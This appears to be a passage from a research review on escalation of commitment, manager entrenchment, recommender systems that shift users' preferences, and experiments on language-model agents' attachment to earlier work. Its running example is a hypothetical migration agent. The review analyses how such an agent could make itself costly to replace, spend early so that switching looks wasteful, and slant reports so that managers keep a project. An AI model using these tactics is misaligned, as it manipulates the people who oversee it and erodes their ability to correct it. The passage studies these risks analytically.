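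The closest replication is by Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, with 400 American participants recruited online. This is how much of the $20 million people gave, on average, to the division that had been funded before:

| Result of the earlier choice | They had chosen the division | A colleague had chosen it |
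|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
| Bad | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

People cut funding after bad results, the opposite of Staw's finding. They also gave more to a division they had picked themselves, whether it had done well or badly. The data did not support Staw's central claim that responsibility matters most when things have gone wrong.

Kanwal and Tran cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that found the sunk-cost effect robust across economic decisions. Pooling cannot fully correct for studies that went unpublished because they found no effect, so the preregistered replication deserves more weight as evidence on Staw's design. It suggests that people modestly favor decisions they made themselves but still respond to bad news about them.

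Even the modest advantage may reflect a difference in opinion that existed before anyone invested anything. Participants who chose a division presumably thought it the better one, while many who inherited a colleague's choice would have picked the other. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-Based Escalation*, tested this explanation by taking people's initial preferences into account, and found that these could explain the effect of responsibility.

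There may also be social reasons to persist. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) found in three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people that others trusted decision-makers more when they escalated their commitment. A manager who has backed A in public could therefore have a reason to stay with it that is unrelated to databases or regret. An agent would not be the first to exploit such tendencies. *The Manipulation of Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Creation of Commitment* (Schwenk, 1985) models how executives can win commitment to their strategies by encouraging particular biases in the people who must carry them out.

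### Liking what one has chosen

Choosing something may change how much a person likes it, even when no money is at stake. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, Brehm (1956) asked women to rate eight household products, let each of them choose one of two to take home, and then asked them to rate the products again. The chosen product's rating usually rose and the rejected one's fell, especially when the two had first been rated similarly. Brehm attributed the change to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of knowing that the rejected product had attractions and the chosen one had faults.

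Psychologists used this design for half a century before Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that it can appear to show a change in preferences when none has occurred. Ratings measure preferences imprecisely, and a person's choice gives the researcher more information about what that person already liked.

Suppose a woman rates a toaster and a lamp at 6 each. She actually likes one at 7 and the other at 5, but her first ratings were too rough to show the difference. When she chooses between them, she takes the one she prefers 80% of the time. If her second ratings are accurate, the chosen product will score 2 points higher than the rejected one in 80% of cases and 2 points lower in 20%, an average gap of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The first ratings had no gap, so her preferences seem to have moved by 1.2 points even though they didn't change.

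Chen and Risen also had some people rate the items twice before choosing. In the second ratings, the items they later chose had already risen relative to the ones they didn't, so the choice could not have caused the change.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change and the Free-Choice Paradigm*, found a faulty assumption in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof. Stable preferences therefore need not always produce the apparent change, but how often they do remains open. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, avoided this problem by using choices that could not reveal existing preferences. Participants believed they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed too briefly to see, but the screen had shown no destinations. They later gave higher ratings to the places they thought they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen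 for them.

*Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled about forty studies that had controlled for the artefact and still found a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Chen and Risen were therefore right about the traditional design, and the older studies probably exaggerated the effect, but choosing does seem to change somewhat how much people like the options.

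Kanwal and Tran add that this happens most when people's initial preferences are weak or uncertain. In the records case, none of the managers has a settled view of B when it appears. An agent that wanted to use the effect would have a reason to get them to choose A themselves, early, rather than decide for them. Asking for their approval would look like deference. However, results for household goods may not apply to a database, and most of these experiments measured opinions soon after the choice.

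### Managers who are costly to replace

Economists have described how an earlier choice can bind a later decision without any psychological effect. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, consider a manager who decides how a company invests. Shareholders can dismiss him, but he can make that expensive by investing in assets that are worth more under his management than under anyone else's.

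Suppose that the company can put 100 into one of two projects. A general project would be worth 130 whoever ran it. A specialised project, in a business this manager happens to know well, would be worth 120 under him and 90 under the best replacement. These numbers are invented, but the steps follow the model's logic:

1. Before the investment, the shareholders would do better with the general project, which gains them 30 rather than 20.
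2. If the manager picks the general project, they can replace him afterwards at no loss, so he cannot demand more than a replacement would.
3. If he picks the specialised project and the money is spent, replacing him would cost them 120 − 90 = 30. He can now demand up to 30 in extra pay, perks or freedom from interference before dismissing him becomes worthwhile.
4. He therefore prefers the specialised project, although it creates 10 less value. If he takes the full 30, the shareholders are left with 90 for an investment that cost them 100.

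Let V_m(I) be the value of an investment of size I under the present manager and V_r(I) its value under the best replacement. Shareholders want the manager to maximise V_m(I) − I. His bargaining power depends on V_m(I) − V_r(I), so he gains from investing more than is best for shareholders as long as that gap keeps growing. Shleifer and Vishny therefore expect managers to expand into fields close to their own background even when something else would pay better.

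The shareholders' goals haven't changed, and they keep the manager because that is now the best way to meet them, not out of confusion or sentiment. The result depends on the manager being free to choose the investment. A board that foresaw the problem could insist on approving large projects, but it would have to know which assets were specialised, and usually the manager is the one who knows. A migration agent could get the same protection by writing conversion programs that only it could maintain.

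### Debts left for a successor

Governments can also bind later governments, and they have particular reason to when they expect to lose office to people with different preferences. *Why a Stubborn Conservative Would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) models a government that wants low public spending and knows its successor will want more. The government cannot set its successor's spending directly, but it can constrain that spending through the amount of debt it leaves.

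The argument works backwards from the successor's decision. Taxes discourage work, and in the model each further increase does more damage than the last. A government that inherits debt has to raise taxes to repay it before it can pay for anything new. Any new spending then requires raising taxes that are already high, which does more economic damage than it would have without the debt, so the successor spends less.

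A simplified version with invented numbers makes this exact. Let g be the successor's spending, b the debt it inherits, and g + b the taxes it must raise. Suppose that it would ideally spend 100, and that it chooses g to minimise

(100 − g)² + (g + b)²

The first term is the successor's dissatisfaction with low spending, and the second is the damage done by taxes. Its best choice of spending is g = (100 − b)/2, where b is the debt it inherits. With no debt, it spends 50 and raises 50 in taxes. With a debt of 40, it spends 30 and raises 70 in taxes. Its ideal level of spending is 100 in both cases.

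Borrowing does harm by the conservative government's own standards, because low taxes now and high taxes later do more damage than steady ones. The "stubborn" conservative of the title cares more about holding down spending than about this damage, so it borrows more than it would if it expected to stay in office. By the same reasoning, a free-spending government that expected a thrifty successor would leave less debt, to make spending cheaper for that successor.

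Some evidence suggests that governments use debt to constrain their successors. Pettersson-Lidbom (2001), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, found that right-wing local governments in Sweden borrowed more when they were likelier to lose the next election, while left-wing ones borrowed less. It is less clear whether this works. Romer and Romer (2009), in *Do Tax Cuts Starve the Beast?*, found no sign that American tax cuts since the Second World War reduced later federal spending. Successors may reverse the tax cuts or borrow more themselves, and a commitment constrains later decision-makers only if they cannot pass the cost on to someone else.

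### Public works that are too far along to stop

Public construction may be where people use early spending most openly to secure later approval. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who said in 1981 that the trick was to get plants under construction before opponents noticed. By the time the opponents challenged the licence, the executive said, the industry would have built so much that "no one in their right mind will stop us".

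Joseph Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, reasoned similarly about the Sydney Opera House. According to *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023), he feared that a successor would drop the project and pressed for building to start in 1959, before the architect had worked out how to construct the roof. Cahill died that year. The building opened in 1973 at a cost of about 102 million Australian dollars, against an original estimate of 7 million. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), which repeated Staw's experiment on a language model, lists the opera house, Denver's airport and the Shoreham nuclear plant among projects that researchers have studied as cases of escalation.

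Low early estimates help a project get far enough that stopping looks absurd. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Costs exceeded estimates in almost nine out of ten projects. The average overrun was 28% across all projects and 45% for railways. Estimates had not improved in seventy years. Honest forecasters should have learnt from so many errors in one direction, so the researchers concluded that promoters had misled the public to get projects approved.

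The figures do not establish that motive. *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that overruns would appear even if every forecast were honest and right on average. Governments tend to approve projects that look cheap, which disproportionately include those whose costs forecasters happened to underestimate. Researchers see overruns because they study only the projects that governments built. *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) objects that early estimates are a poor baseline, since projects often change in scope before and during construction.

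Large projects can also be stopped. The nuclear executive had said that nobody with any sense would abort a $2.5 billion construction project, but in 1984 an Indiana utility abandoned its half-built Marble Hill nuclear plant after spending about that much. In 1993 the United States Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after some $2 billion had been spent and miles of tunnel dug. We can't tell from famous examples on either side how much an early start improves a project's chances. We would have to compare similar projects that started early and late, which is difficult because governments don't assign starting dates at random.

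A legislature's reasons for continuing a project are also hard to determine. In 1981 two American senators defended the half-finished Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, arguing that stopping would waste the $1.1 billion already spent. Arkes and Blumer concede that the senators may have had other motives, but note that they chose to use the sunk cost argument in public. Finishing a nearly complete waterway may also be the best use of the remaining money, even for someone who would have voted against starting it.

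### Changed options and changed preferences

In these cases, the earlier commitment changes either the trade-offs facing whoever decides later or what they want. Persson and Svensson's successor wants what it would have wanted without the debt, but the debt changes what it must give up for each choice. Brehm's participants faced the same two products as before but liked them differently. Either change can lead to the same instruction to carry on, so the instruction doesn't reveal which one occurred.

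In principle, one can tell a change in preferences from a change in options by offering the later chooser the original choice on the original terms. If they would return to their original answer, only their options have changed. The indebted government, for example, would spend 50 again if somebody cancelled its debt. By contrast, someone who had come to prefer the toaster would choose it again from a fresh display.

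Sunk-cost effects can be described as changes in either preferences or options. The theatregoers had the same plays available whatever they had paid, so their preferences differed in the broad sense used for the records case. But they may have disliked waste all along, and those who paid more had more to waste. If "having wasted $15" counts as part of the outcome, only their options differed. The evidence does not settle which description is better, but under either one, an agent's spending can trigger the reaction.

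The records case shows how much of this reaction would be enough. Take a company that has come to want B, so that a finished A is worth 30 to it and B is worth 100. Suppose that its managers compare the two by future costs and benefits, but also count some fraction of the money that a switch would waste as a cost of switching. They will stay with A if that fraction is high enough:

| Already spent on A | Value of finishing A | Value of switching to B | Share of past spending the managers must count to stay with A |
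|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −10 | 40 | More than 250% |
| 40 | 10 | 40 | More than 75% |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | More than 40% |
| 60 | 30 | 40 | More than 17% |

Spending on A changes the company's options by making A cheaper to finish, so even perfectly rational managers have less reason to switch. It also gives waste-averse managers more to regret if they do switch. After spending 20, they would have to be remarkably irrational to continue, but after spending 60, a mild dislike of waste would be enough. An agent that wanted the company to stay with A would therefore benefit from spending quickly and letting the review happen late.

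Whether the agent would benefit from that depends on how it is scored. The agent in the worked example is scored on how much the company values the finished system at the end. If the managers keep A out of reluctance to waste money but still wish they had B, the agent scores 30 − 10 = 20, less than the 40 it could have scored by switching. It gains from keeping A only if the managers come to like A, in which case it scores 90. An agent rewarded for completing the project, or for receiving no order to stop, would gain in both cases.

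To look for the difference, the company could ask its managers which system they would choose if nobody had started on either. If they choose B but are still telling the agent to finish A, they are sticking with A because of the half-finished work, and they can at least argue about whether they should. If they choose A, they may have judged the two systems fairly or the agent may have changed their minds, and the company couldn't tell which from their answer.

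## What do recommender systems show about machines that change their users' preferences?

In simulations, researchers can tell for certain whether a machine changed someone's preferences, because they can look up the simulated person's preferences at every step. Much of this work concerns recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or articles each user sees. Researchers have also run large experiments on real people's feeds, so we can compare how much a recommender would gain by changing its users to how much feeds actually change them.

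### Next clicks and long-run engagement

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a left-leaning user who clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. The recommender shows the user 30 articles and scores a point for each click. Showing only left-wing articles gives an expected 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks.

But suppose that right-wing articles harden this user's own views, and that after eight of them (an invented figure) the user would click on 75% of left-wing articles. Showing eight right-wing articles and then 22 left-wing ones would bring 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks. Compared with showing left-wing articles throughout, this loses 2.4 clicks on the first eight articles and gains 7.7 on the other 22.

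Training a recommender on the total number of clicks therefore rewards it for polarising this user. A recommender trained only on the next click compares click probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 each time and always shows the left-wing article. Polarising the user would still produce more clicks in the long run, but next-click training ignores those later clicks.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) write in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that recommenders traditionally targeted what users want now, but that companies have increasingly tried to maximise long-term engagement. Companies usually do this with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to get the most reward over a whole sequence of actions.

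### Simulated users pushed to extremes

The full simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans had two users on the left, two on the right and one in the centre. Whenever partisan users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a maximum of 75%. The researchers based this on studies which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. The recommender had no access to anyone's preferences, only to what it had shown and what the user had clicked.

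Training produced the same routine with all four partisan users. For about the first quarter of the session, the recommender tried out articles to find out which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed the opposing side's articles, though the user clicked on few of them. After that it mostly showed articles from the user's own side, which the user now clicked on more often. It did not try to polarise the centrist, since nothing it showed would have changed that user's preferences. It also used the routine on partisan users who had not appeared in training.

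A much cruder recommender earned similar rewards. It picked articles at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that training produced a manipulative policy even though a harmless one would have earned about as much reward. But roughly three of the crude recommender's ten random articles would have come from the opposing side, so it also polarised partisans slightly, by accident. A better comparison would be the best policy that never shows partisans the other side's articles.

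Kasirzadeh and Evans call this behaviour "user tampering" and define it without reference to intentions. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation would differ from the one it would have learned to make through the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. The definition would also suit the migration agent. We would compare its reports with those of an agent trained the same way on managers whose opinions never changed.

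They see no quick fix, and argue that remedies such as the counterfactual agent, which pursues the goal people would have stated under a default policy, do not transfer to recommenders. These remedies assume that a user's true preferences do not affect what the system observes next, but a recommender has to learn from those effects. Designers could instead reward the recommender according to a model of what the user liked at the start, but a user who later became interested in politics on their own would keep seeing too little of it.

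### Where next-click training can fail

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) had already shown that training only on the next click can fail to stop a recommender from changing its users. In the paper's terms, an incentive to change users is present whenever changing them would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the system would learn to act on it given enough training, and hidden otherwise. Next-click training leaves the incentive present and relies on keeping it hidden.

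One test is a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point in the current round and gains one point in the next, so a program that always cooperates averages half a point more per round than one that always defects. But a program trained only on the current round should defect, because the benefit of cooperating comes later. With plain training, programs did learn to defect.

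The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program with different settings and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the programs often cooperated. Each program still learned only from the current round, but those that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores when copying took place, so cooperation spread.

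Cooperation also persisted without copying. In three of five runs, a program with no copying kept cooperating even though it counted only the current round. It used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Kasirzadeh and Evans also used. The program usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation. It therefore learned to associate cooperating with points that its previous move had earned.

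Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommender learned to predict which article each reader would click. Putting an article at the top increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. Because of these rules, readers' interests drifted even with plain training. With population-based training, predictions improved faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so a weak recommender could pass a safety test that a better one would fail.

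The researchers tried to fix this by moving programs between copies of the environment, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the game but not on the news site.

Something similar could happen with migration agents. Suppose a supplier trains each agent only on whether this week's report is accurate and useful, but copies the versions whose projects most often win approval. Versions whose reports happened to favour unfinished work would spread, even though their training didn't reward this.

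### A penalty for changing preferences

A next-click recommender can also change its users' preferences without having any incentive to. In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues (2022), it pushed preferences in the same direction as a recommender trained on long-run engagement, though less far. Carroll and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the change itself before a platform deploys a new recommender.

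Their method learns how preferences change from records that a platform already has:

1. The records contain what an earlier recommender offered each user and what the user chose. The researchers trained their model on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each.
2. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates the user's current preferences. A fixed rule turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training improves the estimate by comparing the prediction with what the user actually chose. The researchers have to assume the rule, because the records never show preferences directly.
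3. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the model simulates a user's choice from the first set of items, adds that choice to the history, updates its estimate of the user's preferences and repeats.

A forecast does not show whether a change is bad, so the researchers defined "safe shifts" that they considered unlikely to do harm, and measured how far users moved from them. The first is no change from the user's initial preferences. The second is the "natural" change that would occur if the user saw randomly selected items. The researchers would have preferred to know how preferences develop in someone who could see and consider everything available, but nobody can collect such data. The random selection plays the same role as the default of plain tables in the records case.

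Let u be a user's preferences and x an item, both written as lists of numbers, so that the product x·u is the item's value to that user. The distance from a safe shift is

D = Σ_t E[x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t^safe]

where x_t is the item the user chooses at step t under the new recommender, u_t is what the user prefers by then, and u_t^safe is what the user would have preferred after the safe shift. D is large if users are enjoying things that they would not otherwise have enjoyed.

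The penalised recommender maximises the sum of three values for each chosen item, judged by the user's preferences at the time, by their initial preferences and by their natural ones. The researchers tested it on simulated users who all began with similar preferences. Users' choices were more predictable in some regions of preference than in others, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. These are the results over ten steps, with small differences in the totals due to rounding:

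| Recommender | Value by preferences at the time | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-click, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next-click, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-run recommender got the most engagement, but the items users ended up choosing were worth nothing by their initial preferences. The penalty kept users much closer to both safe shifts. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that few companies would accept willingly. The high total is also weak evidence that users were better off, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. Neither safe shift accounts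 for whether users wanted to change.

Those recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves, which would be risky with real people. When the researchers trained on the learned model instead, the penalty still raised the true total, from 3.36 to 15.52. The model estimated these totals as 7.17 and 15.15, so it ranked the two recommenders correctly, but its estimate for the manipulative one was more than double the true total.

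### Experiments on real feeds

Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate people in practice. Several large experiments have since tested the narrower question of whether changing a feed changes political attitudes.

Academics working with Meta altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of some users during the 2020 US election. In one experiment, they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. People used the platforms less and saw quite different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments showed users fewer posts from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts. Neither change made people less polarised, according to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), which reviews field experiments of this kind.

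These results are hard to interpret. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a chronological feed still contains posts that other users found through the algorithm and shared. The algorithm may also have had its effect before the experiment began.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this second possibility in the summer of 2023 by randomly assigning nearly 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Among people who had already been using the algorithm,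 switching it off had no detectable effect on attitudes. Neither switch significantly changed party identification or hostility towards the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was turned off. The Meta experiments could therefore have found no effect even if the algorithm had already changed people's views. However, the effect on X comes from the quarter of users who were not on the default feed, who may be unusual. If steering lasts in the same way, giving the managers fair reports shortly before the review may not undo months of slanted ones.

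Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, kept the algorithms but changed what they promoted. For six months around the 2024 US election, they used a browser extension to test five new rankings against a control group, with 9,386 participants across Facebook, Reddit and X. The new rankings did things like promoting compassionate posts or adding reliable news. Together, they narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. A ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect of 2.1 degrees.

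People in the Stray experiment spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a feed can sometimes make people less hostile without losing their attention. This weakens the case that a feed has to polarise people to keep them engaged.

Feeds can therefore change attitudes somewhat, but none of these experiments shows that a recommender changed people because it gained from the change. X's algorithm might promote conservative posts because they attract clicks now, and a recommender that optimized only for the next click would do the same. To find user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, we would have to know what the same training would have produced if users could not be influenced, which we can learn from a simulation but not from an experiment on a live feed.

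The simulations show that ordinary training can find a manipulative policy when users' preferences can be changed and changing them increases the reward. But the researchers decide how easily simulated users change. Kasirzadeh and Evans let a user's click rate nearly double within one session of 30 articles. The experiments on X and across the three platforms ran for weeks or months and found average changes of about a tenth of a standard deviation or less. The measures differ, but real people seem much harder to influence than the simulated ones.

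### An agent that gains from one preference

Like a recommender, the migration agent can influence people through its ordinary work, and its training may reward this without anyone intending it to. But a recommender benefits from any preference that is easy to satisfy. The readership of Krueger and colleagues' news site usually narrowed to a single type of reader, and any predictable type would have suited the recommender. The migration agent needs the company to want A, even if a preference for B would be easy to predict.

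In the closest simulation, from the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) rewarded recommenders for moving users' political beliefs in a chosen direction. One was meant to polarise its users and another to depolarise them. Sparr chose those directions in advance, whereas the migration agent's own spending creates its reason to favour A. A streaming service that had paid for the rights to a football league would be in a similar position to the migration agent, because it would gain if its viewers came to like football in particular.

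The migration agent's reason to steer its principal also grows as it puts more into A. A recommender's gain from changing a user's preferences depends on how predictable people are and what it can show them, and does not necessarily rise with each recommendation.

A penalty designed for recommenders could therefore fail here, or even backfire. A recommender does harm by moving people away from what they first wanted, but the migration agent may do harm by keeping the company where it started. Suppose the company began by wanting A and would have come to want B, and the agent has spent 50. As in Carroll and colleagues' penalty, the finished system's value is judged equally by what the company wants at the end, what it wanted at the start and what it would have wanted without steering:

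| What happens | Value by final preference | Value by initial preference | Value by unsteered preference | Average | Average less remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent steers the company back to A and finishes A | 100 | 100 | 30 | 77 | 67 |
| The company comes to want B and the agent switches | 100 | 30 | 100 | 77 | 17 |
| The company comes to want B and the agent finishes A anyway | 30 | 100 | 30 | 53 | 43 |

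Steering scores 50 more than switching with or without the penalty. Worse, the agent now scores more by finishing A against orders than by obeying them, whereas obeying scored more before the penalty.

Leaving out the initial preference helps. Let λ be the weight on the company's unsteered preference and 1 − λ the weight on its final one, and let s be what the agent has spent on A. Steering the company to A then scores

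100(1 − λ) + 30λ − (60 − s) = 40 + s − 70λ

Switching to B scores 40 whatever the weights, so the agent gains by steering unless λ, the weight on the unsteered preference, is at least s/70. After the agent has spent 20, a weight of 29% is enough to remove its reason to steer. The weight has to be 72% after it has spent 50, and 86% after 60. A penalty that worked early in the project could therefore stop working before the review.

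Someone would also have to estimate what the managers would have preferred without the agent's steering. A platform can show random posts to thousands of users and see how their choices change, but the company has only one group of managers and one review, and it can't rerun the project with plainer reports.

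## Do today's language-model agents defend work they have already done?

A language-model agent is a program that chooses its next step by generating text in response to the text it is given. Researchers can rerun it as often as they like with a record of work on A attributed to it, the same record attributed to somebody else, or no record at all, and compare what it does next.

Separate experiments have tested whether models overvalue choices they have made, whether they keep pursuing an old goal after a new instruction, and whether they influence users to win approval. Only the third behavior could be steering. But an agent that overvalues its own work might slant its reports even if it had nothing to gain, so it helps to know how common overvaluing is.

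### Choices a model has already made

The fullest study of escalation is the one by Barkett and colleagues, who ran 6,500 trials on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In 2,000 of them the model acted alone in Staw's investment experiment, playing an executive who had either chosen the first division or taken over from a predecessor who had. This is how much of the later $20 million it gave, on average, to the division already funded:

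| Result of the earlier choice | The model had chosen the division | A predecessor had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |
| Bad | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |

The model cut funding after bad results much more sharply than the people in the replication by Dhanda and colleagues did. It was slightly harsher as the executive responsible for the earlier decision than as a newcomer. The prompt's wording may explain this difference, since only the responsible executive was told that senior management was watching and that the job depended on sound judgment.

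In another 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone and now proposed either to put more into the same division or to move to the other one. The model backed none of the 500 proposals to reinvest after losses. It backed moving to the other division only 12.6% of the time when the first division was failing, but 85.8% of the time when it was recovering. An adviser weighing costs and benefits would hardly be more willing to leave a division when it was doing better.

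Two copies of the model then exchanged three rounds of messages about what to do after a bad result. They escalated in 249 of 251 runs (99.2%) when they decided jointly as peers, and in 115 of 249 (46.2%) when one had the final say and the other only advised. This would matter to companies that let agents consult one another, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The paper also lists 99.2% and 46.2% as the average shares of money that went to the consumer products division. Those shares imply an overall share of about 73%, but the paper gives 48.7%.

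Models acting alone spent the most in the last 2,000 trials. The prompt cast the model as an executive who had championed a now failing division for over twenty years. The executive held stock options tied to the division, feared dismissal, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split, not with the model's choices when playing an executive under less pressure, so we can't tell which of these details mattered.

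The stock options also gave the character a financial reason to favour the division, so a model that played the part well would appear to escalate. The result is therefore poor evidence of a bias in the model. It is better evidence that a model will act on a stake assigned in a prompt, although here it acted by spending money and had nobody to persuade.

Other work has found little sunk-cost effect in isolated decisions. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave short business stories to gpt-oss-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, and compared its answers with and without a sentence about past investment. Across twelve conditions, the largest difference was 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 in people. However, the stories stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, so past spending had little room to change the answers.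 Bose also cites Pagliaro, who found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

The models' training data probably included descriptions of the famous experiments, and this can change how the models behave. Bose also tried the classic conformity test, in which several people give the same wrong answer to an easy question before the subject replies. The model never followed the group when the prompt described a routine task, but it did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Naming the sunk-cost experiment had no such effect. Barkett and colleagues kept the dates from Staw's experiment, 1967 and 1972, so their model could have recognised it, but the model did not reproduce Staw's result.

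Seeing its own earlier answer can make a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then asked again, in most conditions after giving it advice that supposedly came from another model. Sometimes the first answer stayed visible, and sometimes the researchers replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden.

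This design avoids the problem that Chen and Risen found in studies of people, because Gemma's first choice reflected its leanings equally whether the answer was hidden or visible. Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. A migration agent with both tendencies might stay with A while nobody objected, then abandon it as soon as a manager asked about B.

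Choosing between two latitudes involves no work, though. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested something closer to a half-finished project. Their agents had to answer a question by following a chain of four documents, using at most twelve searches or document openings. Some started with a record of ten earlier searches that had followed a false trail. Others started with an equally long record of irrelevant searches, to control for any effect of length.

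In eight of nine models, agents were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the false trail than after a record of irrelevant searches. The effect was largest in Qwen3-Next, which switched in every run with no record, in 87% of runs after irrelevant searches, and in 23.5% after the false trail. In the other seven, the drop between irrelevant searches and the false trail ranged from 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and was 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 for Claude Opus 5. Stronger and more recent models also showed the effect, although most of them switched nearly every time.

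Xiao and Yu also described identical work either as the agent's own or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in any model, so the agents did not seem to be protecting work because it was theirs. Some of the persistence may even have come from the agents following instructions, because the prompt after the false trail asked the agent to continue "from where you left off", which can be read as a request to keep following that trail.

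Telling a model that it did some work may be a poor way to test whether it is attached to that work, however. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models judged an action more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation, especially if they had actually generated it. Simply telling them that the action was theirs had little effect. The migration agent reports on work from its own earlier turns, so its reports could be too favourable to A even if it isn't trying to influence the managers.

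### Old goals after a new instruction

If the managers order a switch to B, the agent must abandon some of its work. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested something similar with four models from 2024, each running a simulated investment fund. The agent's main goal was to invest in companies with low carbon emissions. It was instructed to pursue profit first, return to the main goal once the fund had reached a certain size, and then sell the shares in high-emission companies it had bought along the way.

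Most agents did worse after longer profit phases. Keeping old shares was a bigger failing than buying the wrong new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely the right new shares but kept more of the old ones as the profit phase grew longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, lapsing only slightly after 64 rounds of trading, whereas GPT-4o mini made serious errors after 16.

These agents had less to protect than the migration agent, because a fund can sell its shares and buy others, while the company cannot turn programs written for A into programs for B. Failing to sell therefore looks more like inertia than a defence of earlier spending. To look for the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced everything the agent had done in the profit phase with meaningless sentences. The more of these there were, the worse the agents did later, but filler of the same length in a single message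 had much less effect. The models may have been copying the pattern of their earlier turns. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

Newer models stray less from their goals. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation and told agents to maximise profit while emails and news stories urged them to care about emissions. Every model except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, kept to its goal for 30 rounds with only minor fluctuations. But several did worse when they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had strayed. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept straying.

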